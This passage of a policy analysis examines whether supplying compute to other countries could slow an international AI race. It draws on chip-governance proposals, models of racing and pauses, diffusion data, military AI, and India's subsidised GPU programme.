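Chips are easier to control than uranium in some respects. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. By comparison, each type of nuclear equipment that suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so a country that loses access to new chips falls behind even if it keeps its existing ones.

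Controlling how a country uses its chips is harder than controlling how it uses uranium. Power reactors generally run on uranium enriched to about 5%, while a bomb needs around 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. But the same chips can read X-rays in a hospital or choose targets for an air-defence system, and they look the same in both uses.

A country can keep using a model after it loses access to the chips used to train it. If Brenland trains a model on rented compute and copies the parameters, it can run the model elsewhere after Ardia ends the contract. To prevent this, a supplier has to limit training or keep the parameters from leaving its servers.

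O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, adds that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Denying a country chips therefore harms its people more than denying it uranium would, so a threat to withhold chips is both stronger and harder to justify. Nuclear inspection methods also took decades to develop, and O'Keefe expects AI to need new ones.

### Proposals for conditional access

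In O'Keefe's plan, the United States and its allies would invite other countries to join a group whose members regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and keep dangerous systems away from non-members. Benefit sharing would compensate members for the cost of regulation, and a member that broke the rules would risk losing access to frontier hardware and software.

The benefits could include cheap use of finished models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved inference capacity, training for local staff, or cash. O'Keefe warns that a recipient might leave the agreement but keep the chips or model parameters. Subsidised inference on a supplier's servers therefore looks safer than a gift of hardware, at least to the supplier.

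Belfield proposes two institutions that would support each other. An International AI Agency would set standards for frontier AI, check that countries followed them and promote access to the technology. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. A country that lost its approval could regain access by complying again.

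Some of Belfield's technical measures would let suppliers keep control of chips after they had shipped them:

- A chip could answer timed signals that reveal roughly where it is.
- Slow connections between chips could prevent a buyer from combining them for a frontier training run.
- A chip could need a regular digital certificate to continue working at full speed.
- A large training run could require approval from several parties.

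Slow connections would suit Cormark, since it wants to run models, not train them at the frontier. Certificates would make owned chips almost as easy to withdraw as rented ones. But certificates would also weaken Brenland's ability to resume racing, and in Stafford and Trager's model that ability makes the leader keep its side of the deal.

Belfield expected smuggling to remain small. Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, which suggests that smuggling under a chip agreement would be more common than Belfield expected. This matters most for a country like Brenland, which could use smuggled chips to break its promise while appearing to keep it.

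A more basic difficulty is that, under these proposals, the training of large models is far easier to check than ordinary deployment. Belfield's domestic rules could require independent tests before a company releases a frontier model, but they would not show whether a ministry in Cormark had tested that model on its own citizens' records. To find that out, Ardia would have to reward evidence of completed trials, and someone would have to inspect the trials as well as the chips.

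### When the leader slows and the follower does not

Ardia might decide to slow down first and hope that Brenland follows. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan examines what happens if Brenland does not. Brenland, again six months behind, runs at full speed and learns about safety half as fast as Ardia. The table gives the probability of a global catastrophe if the danger ends when one country completes its AI development, and if it lasts until both have done so.

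| What the leader does | Danger ends with the first to finish | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of its compute on capability research and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Slows down whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

Gan uses the same dangerous scenario as the model of laboratories, so the comparisons are more useful than the levels. A pause by the leader helps a lot if the leader can still finish first and somehow end the danger from its rival. Otherwise it helps very little, because the follower eventually reaches the same dangerous stage with less knowledge of safety.

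The risk ceiling can even increase risk. It slows the leader late in development, when its models are most capable, so the follower catches up when the danger is greatest. The same ceiling would reduce risk if the leader had no rival.

The leader's pause lowers the risk much more if the leader shares its safety research. If the danger lasts until both countries finish, and the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety in addition to doing its own research, the leader's 12-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe to 47%, compared with 94% without sharing. If both countries race, the same sharing lowers it only from 99% to 94%, because the leader's research needs time to produce something worth adopting.

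This makes safety research attractive for Ardia to share, because in Gan's model it doesn't help the follower catch up. But as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, safer technology may tempt Brenland to deploy what it had been holding back. Ardia could reduce this risk by sharing the research under an agreement that also limits what Brenland deploys.

### Why a compute bargain may not last

If both countries agree to pause, each still has to worry that the other will advance in secret. Their compute keeps growing during the pause, so the later a secret programme starts, the faster it can catch up. In Gan's main example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 months after a two-year pause.

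The shorter this time is, the more monitoring the countries need to deter cheating. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to at least 31.8 months. Remote access could help if it let a supplier monitor a rival's compute more cheaply than inspectors could.

Giving Brenland compute in exchange for restraint can shorten the period in which restraint is possible, unless the supplier makes sure that the compute can't support a secret research programme. In the main example, the follower's own research is equivalent to what less than 2% of the leader's compute would produce. If that figure is instead about 7%, and the follower learns correspondingly less from the leader, the agreement lasts only 8 months. At about 18%, it lasts two and a half months.

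The agreement lasts longer if the follower verifiably does as much safety research as the leader during the pause, because cooperation becomes safer for both and cheating becomes less tempting. In Gan's example, it lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9. A supplier could pay for this research directly, which would give Brenland something of value without speeding up its forbidden programme.

The threat to resume racing must also be believable. In the most dangerous version of Gan's scenario, a race from the start of the pause would have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, and the follower knows it. A race becomes safe enough for the threat to work only after about six months of safety research, and by month 10.4 monitoring is again too expensive. This problem affects any bargain that depends on the fear of a new race, including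 Stafford and Trager's.

### Diversion to military use

A recipient can use civilian help for military purposes without diverting anything the supplier has inspected. A former IAEA inspector said that the uranium for Pakistan's weapons came from sources the agency's aid programme had helped develop. The agency inspected the uranium in Pakistan's declared power programme, but other uranium from those sources went into weapons.

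Compute makes this easier. Brenland could move its hospitals' work onto donated chips and give the army the chips the hospitals had been using, just as it could use chips meant for safety tests to free others for improving performance. To detect the change, Ardia would need to know about all of Brenland's compute, including the machines its generals most want to hide.

Remote access prevents the army from secretly using the supplied chips only if the supplier can tell what the chips are being used for. A large training run is easy to recognise, but a hospital's requests are much harder to distinguish from a military planner's without reading them. Some of the monitoring Belfield describes would deliberately hide the content of the work, which would make it more acceptable to recipients but less useful against military diversion.

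Written conditions are a weak safeguard when reviewers don't know enough about a project to enforce them. The IAEA has required recipients since 1960 to certify that they won't use its aid for military purposes. Yet when American officials flagged 1,565 aid projects as possible proliferation risks between 1998 and 2006, only 3% of the descriptions they had received contained more than a title.

Diversion may be a tolerable risk in Cormark's case, because a modest inference cluster would not make it a major military power. But it could defeat the purpose of supplying Brenland, because compute meant to reassure its generals might help them field the air defences they had promised to keep testing.

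### When conditions become coercion

Suppliers may also use their power for purposes other than safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended that the Trump administration use chips as leverage to make deals with "geopolitical swing states", meaning countries that might side with either great power. CNAS (2025) advised the United States to continue building data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep those countries from overtaking it in compute. It also suggested offering other countries access to useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for frontier compute of their own.

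These may be sensible aims for American foreign policy, but they are different from asking a country to finish its tests before it deploys AI. Requiring Cormark to complete a trial before using a medical model protects its patients, while requiring it to vote with Ardia at the United Nations protects nobody from a badly tested model. Once Ardia can cut off compute because Cormark skipped a trial, it can also threaten to do so over a vote.

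Cormark has little defence against this, since it can't threaten to join the race. Belfield acknowledges that a chip agreement might seem arrogant and unfair, as the NPT does to some countries, because it would separate countries allowed to have a powerful technology from those that aren't. If resentment increased enmity, it could give a recipient another reason to hurry, and the fear of losing access might push the recipient to seek its own compute.

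Clear limits on the supplier would help. O'Keefe wants recipients to take the lead in deciding which benefits they need, and suggests procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone. Belfield's idea of requiring several parties to approve a training run could also be applied to decisions to cut off compute. If several countries had to agree before anyone cut off Cormark's compute, Ardia could still punish Cormark for skipping a trial but would find it harder to do so over an unwelcome vote.

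Competition between suppliers also gives recipients some protection, but it weakens good conditions along with bad ones. O'Keefe notes that China may offer technology with fewer demands, and Miller cites research suggesting that competing nuclear suppliers lowered their export standards to win customers. If Brenland offered Cormark the same compute without requiring trials, Ardia would have to drop its condition, offer Cormark more in return for accepting it, or lose the customer.

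## What decides how quickly a country adopts AI

Cormark's choice between Ardia's compute and Brenland's affects how carefully it deploys AI only if a shortage of compute was making it hasty. The argument for sharing compute assumes that it was. But a shortage could just as well slow a country down, because a country can't easily deploy AI that it can't run, pay for or staff. Research on diffusion, the spread of a technology through and between economies after its invention, helps to show which effect is more common, though it covers how quickly countries adopt a technology far better than how carefully they do so.

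### Arrival and intensity

Economists who study diffusion separate when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively the country then uses it. Suppose Ardia gets its first telephones in 1880 and eventually has 60 for every 100 people. Cormark could lag behind Ardia in two ways. It could get its first telephones in 1920 but still reach 60 per 100 people, or it could get them in 1890 but never pass 10. On a graph of telephones per 100 people over time, a later arrival shifts Cormark's curve to the right, and less intensive use lowers it.

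*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) estimated when 166 countries adopted 15 technologies over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries.

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Mestieri found that technologies now reach poor countries much sooner after reaching rich ones than they used to, but that the gap in how intensively countries use them has widened. In a working-paper version, they estimated that these trends account for 80% of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820.

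AI shows the same pattern more strongly. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, lower-income countries adopted the steam engine widely about 80 years after high-income countries began using it. The lag was 40 years for electricity, 20 years for computers and the internet, and only months for ChatGPT. More than 70% of ChatGPT's traffic came from the United States when it launched in November 2022, but within six months half came from middle-income countries.

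AI use is more intense in richer countries. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with about 5% in middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. These figures leave out people without internet access, so the gap between whole populations is even wider.

A chatbot can arrive this quickly because it runs in someone else's data centre. Cormark's clerks need only a phone and a connection to use one, whereas electric lighting required a power station nearby. A shortage of domestic compute therefore hardly delays AI's arrival, but it might still limit how much AI a country uses.

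In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the countries that gain most from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, are those that spread them through many industries, which are not always those that invent them. He argues that this takes a large supply of ordinary engineers, and schools and institutions to train them. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial power partly because it had more mechanical engineers who could put new machinery to use across its economy. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) summarises work by Comin and Hobijn that supports a similar view. They find that countries adopt a new technology sooner if they adopted its predecessors early and their workers have the skills to use it.

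Ding's theory is about which great powers grow richer over decades, so it does not directly predict which countries will deploy AI without a trial. But if it holds for AI, a country that receives chips but not engineers will still be behind in the way that matters most for its economy, and any fear that comes from being behind will remain.

### AI use in countries with little compute

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. The estimated share is highest in the United Arab Emirates, at 70.1%, followed by Singapore, at 63.4%. Microsoft based these estimates on anonymised data from its own products, adjusted for differences between countries in devices, operating systems, internet access and population.

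The United States has received 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022, but it ranks only 21st in AI adoption. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major AI cluster in the Carnegie Endowment's study of compute, but their people use AI about as much as Americans do, or more.

| Country | Share of working-age people using generative AI | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 39.5% | No publicly known major cluster |
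| South Korea | 37.1% | No publicly known major cluster |
| United States | 31.3% | About 72% of world supply since 2022 |
| Italy | 30.2% | No publicly known major cluster |

South Korea's share has risen by 43% since June 2025, the fastest growth in the world, and the rise did not come from building more compute. ChatGPT use surged there in the second half of 2025 after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was substantially better at Korean. Language seems to matter in other countries too. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) cites evidence that countries whose languages are common in training data have adopted generative AI at about twice the rate of other countries.

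Income and the kind of work people do are also good predictors. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) compares three datasets on AI adoption and finds that national differences largely follow income and the share of white-collar jobs. Once both are accounted for, a separate measure of how far AI could affect a country's work explains almost nothing more. Anthropic found in 2025 that use of its model Claude was about 0.7% higher per head in a country with 1% higher GDP per head. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, sometimes cited alongside these figures, scores 174 economies on infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. It measures how ready a country is for AI, not how much it uses.

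None of this isolates the effect of compute, because rich countries tend to have both more compute and more office workers, and *The Jagged Global Economy* does not include compute in these comparisons. Still, if domestic compute strongly limited everyday use, we would not expect Australia to be eight points ahead of the United States.

The poorest countries have little compute and use little AI, but they also lack more basic things, such as widespread internet access. Microsoft puts AI use at 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South, and the gap has grown from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points since the first half of 2025. About 90% of people in the North use the internet, compared with 66% in the South. Dividing AI users by internet users gives roughly 31% and 23%. This rough adjustment shrinks the North's relative lead from about 80% to 30%, and it doesn't account for differences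 in digital skills, income or language.

Use grew at similar rates in both regions over that period, by about 20% in the North and about 18% in the South. The gap in percentage points widened mainly because the South started from a lower level.

These data have serious gaps. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), Microsoft's measure covers selected websites and apps but not AI built into other software. Microsoft assigns some countries their region's average because it has too little data on them, and its estimates for Russia, Iran and parts of China are especially uncertain. The measure therefore can't show whether China, the closest real counterpart to Brenland, uses AI more or less than expected given its compute.

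Counting users also obscures the kind of use for which compute matters most, because someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe in three months counts as much as an engineer who runs a dozen AI agents all day.

### What firms and governments lack

The World Bank surveyed more than 4,200 firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and the United States. About a fifth of firms with 5 to 19 workers in the six developing countries had adopted AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. That gap is far smaller than the one between whole populations. But the survey covered only formal firms with at least five workers, and more than half of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed.

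In the developing countries, firms that did not use AI most often cited a lack of knowledge or the cost, and these were also the main reasons firms already using AI did not use more. Cheaper compute could reduce the cost, but a shopkeeper in Nairobi would still have to work out which tool is worth buying. Firms with better management and a record of innovation were much more likely to adopt AI.

Management matters in rich countries too. *From Exposure to Adoption* cites research that attributes most of the United States' lead over Europe in AI adoption at work to differences in how firms manage their staff. But many European countries are ahead of the United States in Microsoft's data, which include private use. A country can evidently have many people who use AI and still have employers who are slow to organise work around it.

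Governments report similar obstacles. In a World Bank survey of 57 governments, those in poorer countries named data quality and availability as the main barrier to using AI in their own offices. For services that deal directly with the public, they more often named skills and connectivity. The World Bank does not report compute as an obstacle, but it does report budget constraints and old computer systems, either of which could include compute.

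Government purchases suggest that poorer countries' governments adopt AI slowly. The World Bank used an AI model to search 6.1 million public contracts for purchases of AI for back-office work. It found 11,156 such contracts in 40 high-income countries, or about 279 per country, compared with about 27 per country in the lower-middle-income group and 18 in the low-income group. Richer governments also publish more of their contracts, so the true gap is probably smaller, but it would have to be far smaller to suggest that poorer governments are rushing. Poorer governments mostly buy predictive AI, such as systems that forecast floods or flag suspicious spending, which typically needs much less compute than large language models.

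### Slow adoption can still be careless

A government that adopts AI slowly may still fail to check it. The World Bank warns that governments without good evidence may wait, or buy systems that are ineffective or don't suit their needs. Such evidence is scarce everywhere. Only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

The World Bank's examples show what checks can catch:

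- In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from high-income countries recommended far too many laboratory tests.
- A British model for assessing suspected COVID-19 patients became much less accurate when researchers tested it on data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different.
- A system that screened for diabetic eye disease rejected more than 20% of nurses' images because the lighting in the clinics differed from that in its training data.
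- In Bangladesh, a system that used mobile phone records was worse than traditional methods at identifying poor households for cash payments.

These problems came from differences between the places where developers built the systems and the places where people used them, not from a shortage of compute, so faster chips would have produced the same bad advice. Someone has to test for such differences locally, which takes local data, staff and time.

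The World Bank also does not attribute any of these failures to fear of a rival. If a ministry buys a poor system because nobody there knows how to evaluate it, the deployment is careless but not hasty.

Fear plays some part in civilian purchases. The Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* describes how private-sector hype makes governments in low- and middle-income countries afraid of being left behind. It adds that failed deployments, inexperienced vendors and expensive dependence on one vendor were common in government technology purchases even before AI. This is the best support here for the idea that countries behind in AI rush to adopt it. But this fear comes from salesmanship, and a minister who has just received a large supply of compute might be more exposed to vendors.

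### How a gap in investment can speed a country up

The investment gap, the difference in what countries spend on AI capacity, could make a government imitate the leader as fast as it can. Clancy and Naugle describe how this might happen in *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of how countries compete for control over their own AI. The model is a diagram of causes and effects, with no equations or estimates yet. Its central loop has four steps:

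1. Growing use of AI creates a demand for chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers that exceeds what the country has.
2. The government notices the gap and invests.
3. New capacity arrives after a delay, which differs from one input to another, so chips may stand idle while the country waits for a power line.
4. The new capacity allows more use of AI, which creates the next shortage.

A second loop starts when the government compares its AI power with an adversary's. If the adversary looks threatening, the government invests more, the adversary does the same, and an arms race can follow. Each country may also try to damage the other's capacity. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's deliberate attack on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 as an example.

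The fourth step is a reason to doubt that a subsidy will make a country less hasty. If Brenland receives enough chips to close today's gap, it will use more AI and soon run short again. The shortage stops growing only when Brenland reaches a limit that money can't raise, such as its electricity supply. The second loop depends on Brenland's position relative to Ardia, so a subsidy to Brenland could also lead Ardia to spend more.

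Clancy and Naugle present these dynamics as hypotheses and have not tested them. Their model also leaves out checks before deployment, so it can explain why a country would hurry to build but not to deploy. The two may be connected through delays, because a new data centre takes years to build, while a ministry can rent a model the same day. A government under pressure to show progress may therefore deploy rented AI early while it waits for its own capacity, and getting compute sooner could relieve that pressure.

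Some writers urge countries without frontier developers to compete in deploying AI because they can't compete in building models. In *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, which the British defence think tank RUSI published in February 2026, guest authors Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern argue that for most purposes, a model near the frontier is good enough if a country uses it widely. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source AI Critical for Middle Powers Global Standing* makes a similar case for building on models that anyone can download.

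McDonald, Attridge and MacEachern call this a deployment race, and a shortage of compute is one of the reasons for entering it, but they want Britain and Canada to win by testing better. They propose common standards, shared evaluation of AI systems and joint procurement, so that a company could satisfy both governments with one set of tests. If that worked, the two countries would deploy sooner without being hasty, because they would not skip any tests. The risk is that ministers pursue faster adoption and postpone the shared testing, because an adoption target is easier to announce than a working test centre.

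Britain has taken some steps toward caution. In April 2026, its technology secretary promised to work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security, and planned to publish advice on evaluating models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Being too far behind to win the race to build models may even help a country be careful. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* argues that middle powers can ask how best to deploy AI because they were never going to win that race and don't have to.

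### How the same gap can slow it down

A country that lacks compute usually lacks other resources too, and these shortages can slow its adoption of AI however anxious it is. *From Divide to Delivery*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that upgrading infrastructure for AI often takes more capital and technical capacity than governments can raise quickly. According to the World Bank, more than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy by June 2026, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries that had.

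*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) offers a simple way to think about a country that imports its AI. The paper assumes that the country catches up at the rate

dA/dt = ρ × T × (F − A),

where A is how effective AI is in the country, F is the same measure at the world frontier, ρ is the general speed of diffusion, and T is the country's openness to trade and investment or its capacity to absorb new technology. The further behind the country is, the faster it gains, because it has more to copy. But if T is close to zero, it hardly gains at all.

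If the frontier improves at a steady pace, the equation implies that the country ends up 1/(ρ × T) years behind. If ρ × T is 0.5, the country trails by two years, and if better training doubles T, it trails by one. Domestic compute does not appear in the equation, so a subsidy shortens the delay only if it raises T, for example by giving local engineers something to practise on. The paper uses the equation to illustrate how its main model could cover several countries and does not estimate it from data.

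The gap could affect how thoroughly a country checks an AI system as well as how quickly it adopts one. In an invented example, Cormark has an AI system that processes insurance claims for foreign clients and would save $2 million a month. Without a trial, there is a 20% chance of a failure that costs $100 million. A six-month trial would cut that chance to 5%.

| Cormark's situation | Savings lost during the trial | Expected losses avoided | Better choice |
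|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $12 million | $15 million | Run the trial |
| Too few staff, so savings are halved | $6 million | $15 million | Run the trial |
| A neighbour would take contracts worth $5 million | $17 million, including contracts | $15 million | Skip it |
| Cheaper compute raises savings to $3 million a month | $18 million | $15 million | Skip it |

The third row is the case that advocates of sharing compute have in mind, since fear of a rival is what makes Cormark skip the trial. But Cormark loses little by waiting when it is short of staff, and it loses more when compute is cheaper. In the last row, Cormark skips the trial although it fears no rival. By the definition used here, that is careless rather than hasty, but clients whose claims go wrong are harmed either way.

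Most advice to poor countries is to use AI without trying to own much of its infrastructure. In *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, written for the Center for Global Development, Grigorian (2026) argues that high public debt leaves many governments little room for expensive AI industrial policies, and that governments often measure the full cost of these policies poorly. Grigorian thinks they would do better to improve governance and help businesses use AI productively. At the launch of a World Bank report, the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance*, 2026).

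If governments accept this advice, the investment gap will matter less to them. But the World Bank also warns that countries risk being left behind if they fail to embrace AI, and a minister could take that as a reason to hurry.

Richer middle powers may be slow to adopt AI for a different reason. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that most of them underestimate how fast AI is improving. When the Biden administration sorted countries into tiers that limited their access to American chips, the affected governments protested remarkably little, except for the United Arab Emirates, which negotiated for chips. Leicht expects other advanced economies to fall further behind gradually, without any single event bad enough to alarm them.

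This is one analyst's reading of government behaviour, and later announcements suggest that some middle powers are paying more attention. But where Leicht is right, the first premise fails, because being behind cannot make a government hasty if it does not know it is behind. Offering subsidised compute would be one way of telling it, and the news could improve its policy or frighten it.

### Armies

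Haste should be easiest to find in military AI, because an army can lose a war by adopting it late. Ariga (2026) reports in *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* that some states are racing to put AI into logistics, cyber operations and command systems, while others want robust risk assessments and human control.

British and American officials have argued for removing procedures because of the danger of being slow. Britain's chief of the defence staff, Richard Knighton, said that the side that adopts technology faster will win, according to City AM's *UK defence chief*. He created a task force that can bypass the usual procurement and recruitment rules to deploy AI sooner. A military that buys a system quickly can still test it properly, though, because those rules are not safety checks.

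The American case is closer to haste as defined here. In a January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race and told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. He included obstacles in testing and certification among those the department should remove. These instructions do not prove that anyone skipped a particular test, but they came from the country with the most compute, so a shortage of compute cannot explain them.

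An army's own organisation often slows its adoption of new technology. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers spread to few navies because they require a great deal of money and reorganisation. An innovation that is cheap but disruptive can favour newcomers, because an established force has more habits and careers to protect. In a 2018 article on AI and the balance of power, Horowitz added that military AI would spread more quickly if it grew out of commercial technology than if armies had to develop it themselves.

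Some of the AI that matters most on the battlefield needs very little compute. Kateryna Bondar's 2025 CSIS report on autonomous warfare in Ukraine describes small models, trained on small datasets, that run on cheap chips inside drones. They steer a drone through the last part of its flight, when jamming often cuts the pilot's signal. Bondar reports that this raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Ukraine has no frontier developer and far less compute than the great powers, but it adopted these systems quickly because it was at war.

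Cormark's army could do the same with a few thousand dollars' worth of chips and a supply of drones, so denying it data-centre compute would not stop it. Nor would more compute remove its reason to hurry. Chatham House (2026) suggests that heavy defence spending and investment in AI with civilian and military uses may give smaller powers a chance to catch up with the leaders, though these also give their neighbours more to fear.

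Compute matters more for other military work. An army that wants AI to search satellite images of a whole front, plan operations or run thousands of cyber agents needs a lot of inference, and in wartime it may not be able to rely on a foreign cloud. McDonald, Attridge and MacEachern accept that an advantage of a few milliseconds may matter in certain military domains. An air-defence system such as Brenland's falls between the two. The software that tracks a missile has to run near the launcher, but training and simulating it could take up a large data centre.

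With extra compute, Brenland's generals could use those simulations to test the system against many more kinds of attack before relying on it, which could make them more careful. But the simulations are only as good as the generals' knowledge of real attacks. For this reason, McDonald, Attridge and MacEachern propose joint test sites and war games under realistic conditions, with results that feed into decisions about what to buy. Brenland would need live trials, trained crews and commanders willing to delay a system that fails, and Ardia can't supply those by shipping chips.

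## What subsidised compute programmes have delivered

Governments were subsidising compute long before anyone proposed doing so to slow an AI race. Their programmes mostly serve domestic users, but they show how much compute public money can provide, who uses it, and what governments ask for in return.

### Four kinds of public compute

Public compute is computing capacity built, rented or subsidised with public money for chosen users. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) sorts the programmes into four types, based on more than 20 interviews with policymakers and experts.

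| Family | How it works | Examples | A drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| General supercomputers | The state runs large machines for many kinds of science | US Department of Energy laboratories, Europe's EuroHPC | The money may spread too thinly over different kinds of compute |
| AI clusters | The state provides machines designed for AI | Britain's AI Research Resource, the US National AI Research Resource | The spending may strengthen companies that already dominate the market |
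| Distributed networks | Public money supports many smaller centres | China's municipal data centres, India's Open Cloud Compute | Nobody has tried it on a very large scale |
| Vouchers and subsidies | Users buy commercial capacity at a discount | India's IndiaAI Mission | The subsidy may simply go to established companies |

The type of programme affects how closely a government can supervise users. If the government runs the machine, it can refuse a job or stop one halfway. If it hands out vouchers, the cloud company runs the job, so the government has to put any safety conditions in the contract beforehand.

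### India's chips and their users

The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of about $1.25 billion. The programme mostly belongs to the fourth family. Cloud companies bid to rent out GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip). The lowest bid for each type of chip sets its price, and the government pays up to 40% of that price for approved users.

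India found suppliers easily. Its target was 10,000 GPUs, and by March 2025 bidders had offered 14,517, according to a ministerial reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament. By February 2026 the number was above 38,000, according to PIB, the government's press office.

Officials usually quote a price of 65 rupees (about 75 cents) per GPU-hour, which is close to the average bid of 115 rupees minus a 40% subsidy. Chips suited to training large models cost more. The lowest bid for an H100 in May 2025 was 153 rupees an hour, according to veda.ng, an independent website that collects the programme's parliamentary records. Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025) reports that a minister quoted 92 rupees that July, which matches the H100 bid minus 40%.

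These prices are low. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), part of the Indian Institute of Science, found that international cloud companies charged between $3.67 and $4.10 an hour for an A100, which is older and weaker than an H100. Amazon's cloud business, one of those companies, helped fund the research.

Government bodies received the most grants. They had 78 of the 190 projects approved under the India AI Mission by March 2026, while startups and small firms had 46 and researchers or universities had 27, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026). By August, 237 projects had been approved, with a total of 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

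The official total of 9.3 million GPU-hours for all 237 projects equals only about ten days of use for each of the 38,000 GPUs. But that total almost certainly leaves out the largest users. Sarvam AI, a startup that builds language models for India, reportedly got 4,096 H100s for six months, which is about 18 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the official total.

The subsidies don't match the official hours either. At the H100 price, a 40% subsidy on 9.3 million hours would cost about 570 million rupees. By May 2026, IndiaAI's web page *Number of Our Users* listed subsidies of 13.3 billion rupees, or roughly $150 million. If both figures are correct, most of the money went to a few companies and universities that train large models, although government bodies had the most projects.

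### Why most of India's chips stood idle

Cloud companies committed far more GPUs to the programme than anyone used. In early 2026, the Economic Times reported the following figures from a letter that IndiaAI had sent to its suppliers, and veda.ng reproduces them:

| Stage | GPUs | Share of those committed |
|---|---|---|
| Committed by cloud companies | 33,099 | 100% |
| Assigned to users | 12,638 | 38% |
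| In use | 7,418 | 22% |

The Centre for Society and Policy gives a much higher figure of 22,754 GPUs allocated by November 2025, which it took from the programme's website. The website may add up grants that run at different times, which could count the same GPU more than once. The letter is probably the better guide to how many chips were in use at once.

TelecomLive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes the underuse to slow allocation, long deployment times and users' lack of money. A startup that gets the full subsidy still has to pay the other 60% of the price. Applicants must submit a detailed proposal, and a committee reviews every request that is large or seeks a subsidy. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) describes this as replacing a financial barrier with an administrative one. Because cheap compute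 is scarce, the government has to take time to decide who deserves it.

Some users could not plan around the compute they received. *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) cites a consultant who said that a seven-day limit on leases put longer jobs at risk, and that founders wanted predictable access more than a lower price. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, complained of past failures at AIRAWAT, a public AI supercomputer. He also thought that India lacked data and experienced researchers, and that 50,000 H100s would not make up for a shortage of text in Indian languages.

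A parliamentary committee found that the programme was slow to spend its money. It had spent 11% of its revised budget for the first year and, by December 2025, 32% of the second year's, according to ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026). Together, that was less than 3% of the five-year total. Officials blamed the time it took to set up the organisation, consult interested groups and write guidelines. For 2026–27, the ministry asked for 20 billion rupees and got 10 billion.

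Demand was still weak in October 2026. *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (Business Standard, 2026) quotes a senior official as saying there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government planned to let suppliers sell spare capacity abroad at commercial rates. It also changed the terms for the next 10,000 GPUs, so that it would buy five years of computing time in advance and hand it out as people applied.

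The low use of India's subsidised chips counts against the premise that a shortage of compute makes countries anxious. If Indian ministries and companies had been desperate for chips, there should have been a waiting list. But low use does not prove that people had all the compute they wanted, because some could not afford their share of the price and others may have given up on applying. Either way, India's experience shows that a government can arrange for tens of thousands of chips without relieving much of a shortage.

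### What the subsidy bought

Among subsidised developers, Sarvam has launched two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and others have produced speech, video and multilingual models, according to ANI. These may serve Indian users better than foreign models do, but they are not at the frontier.

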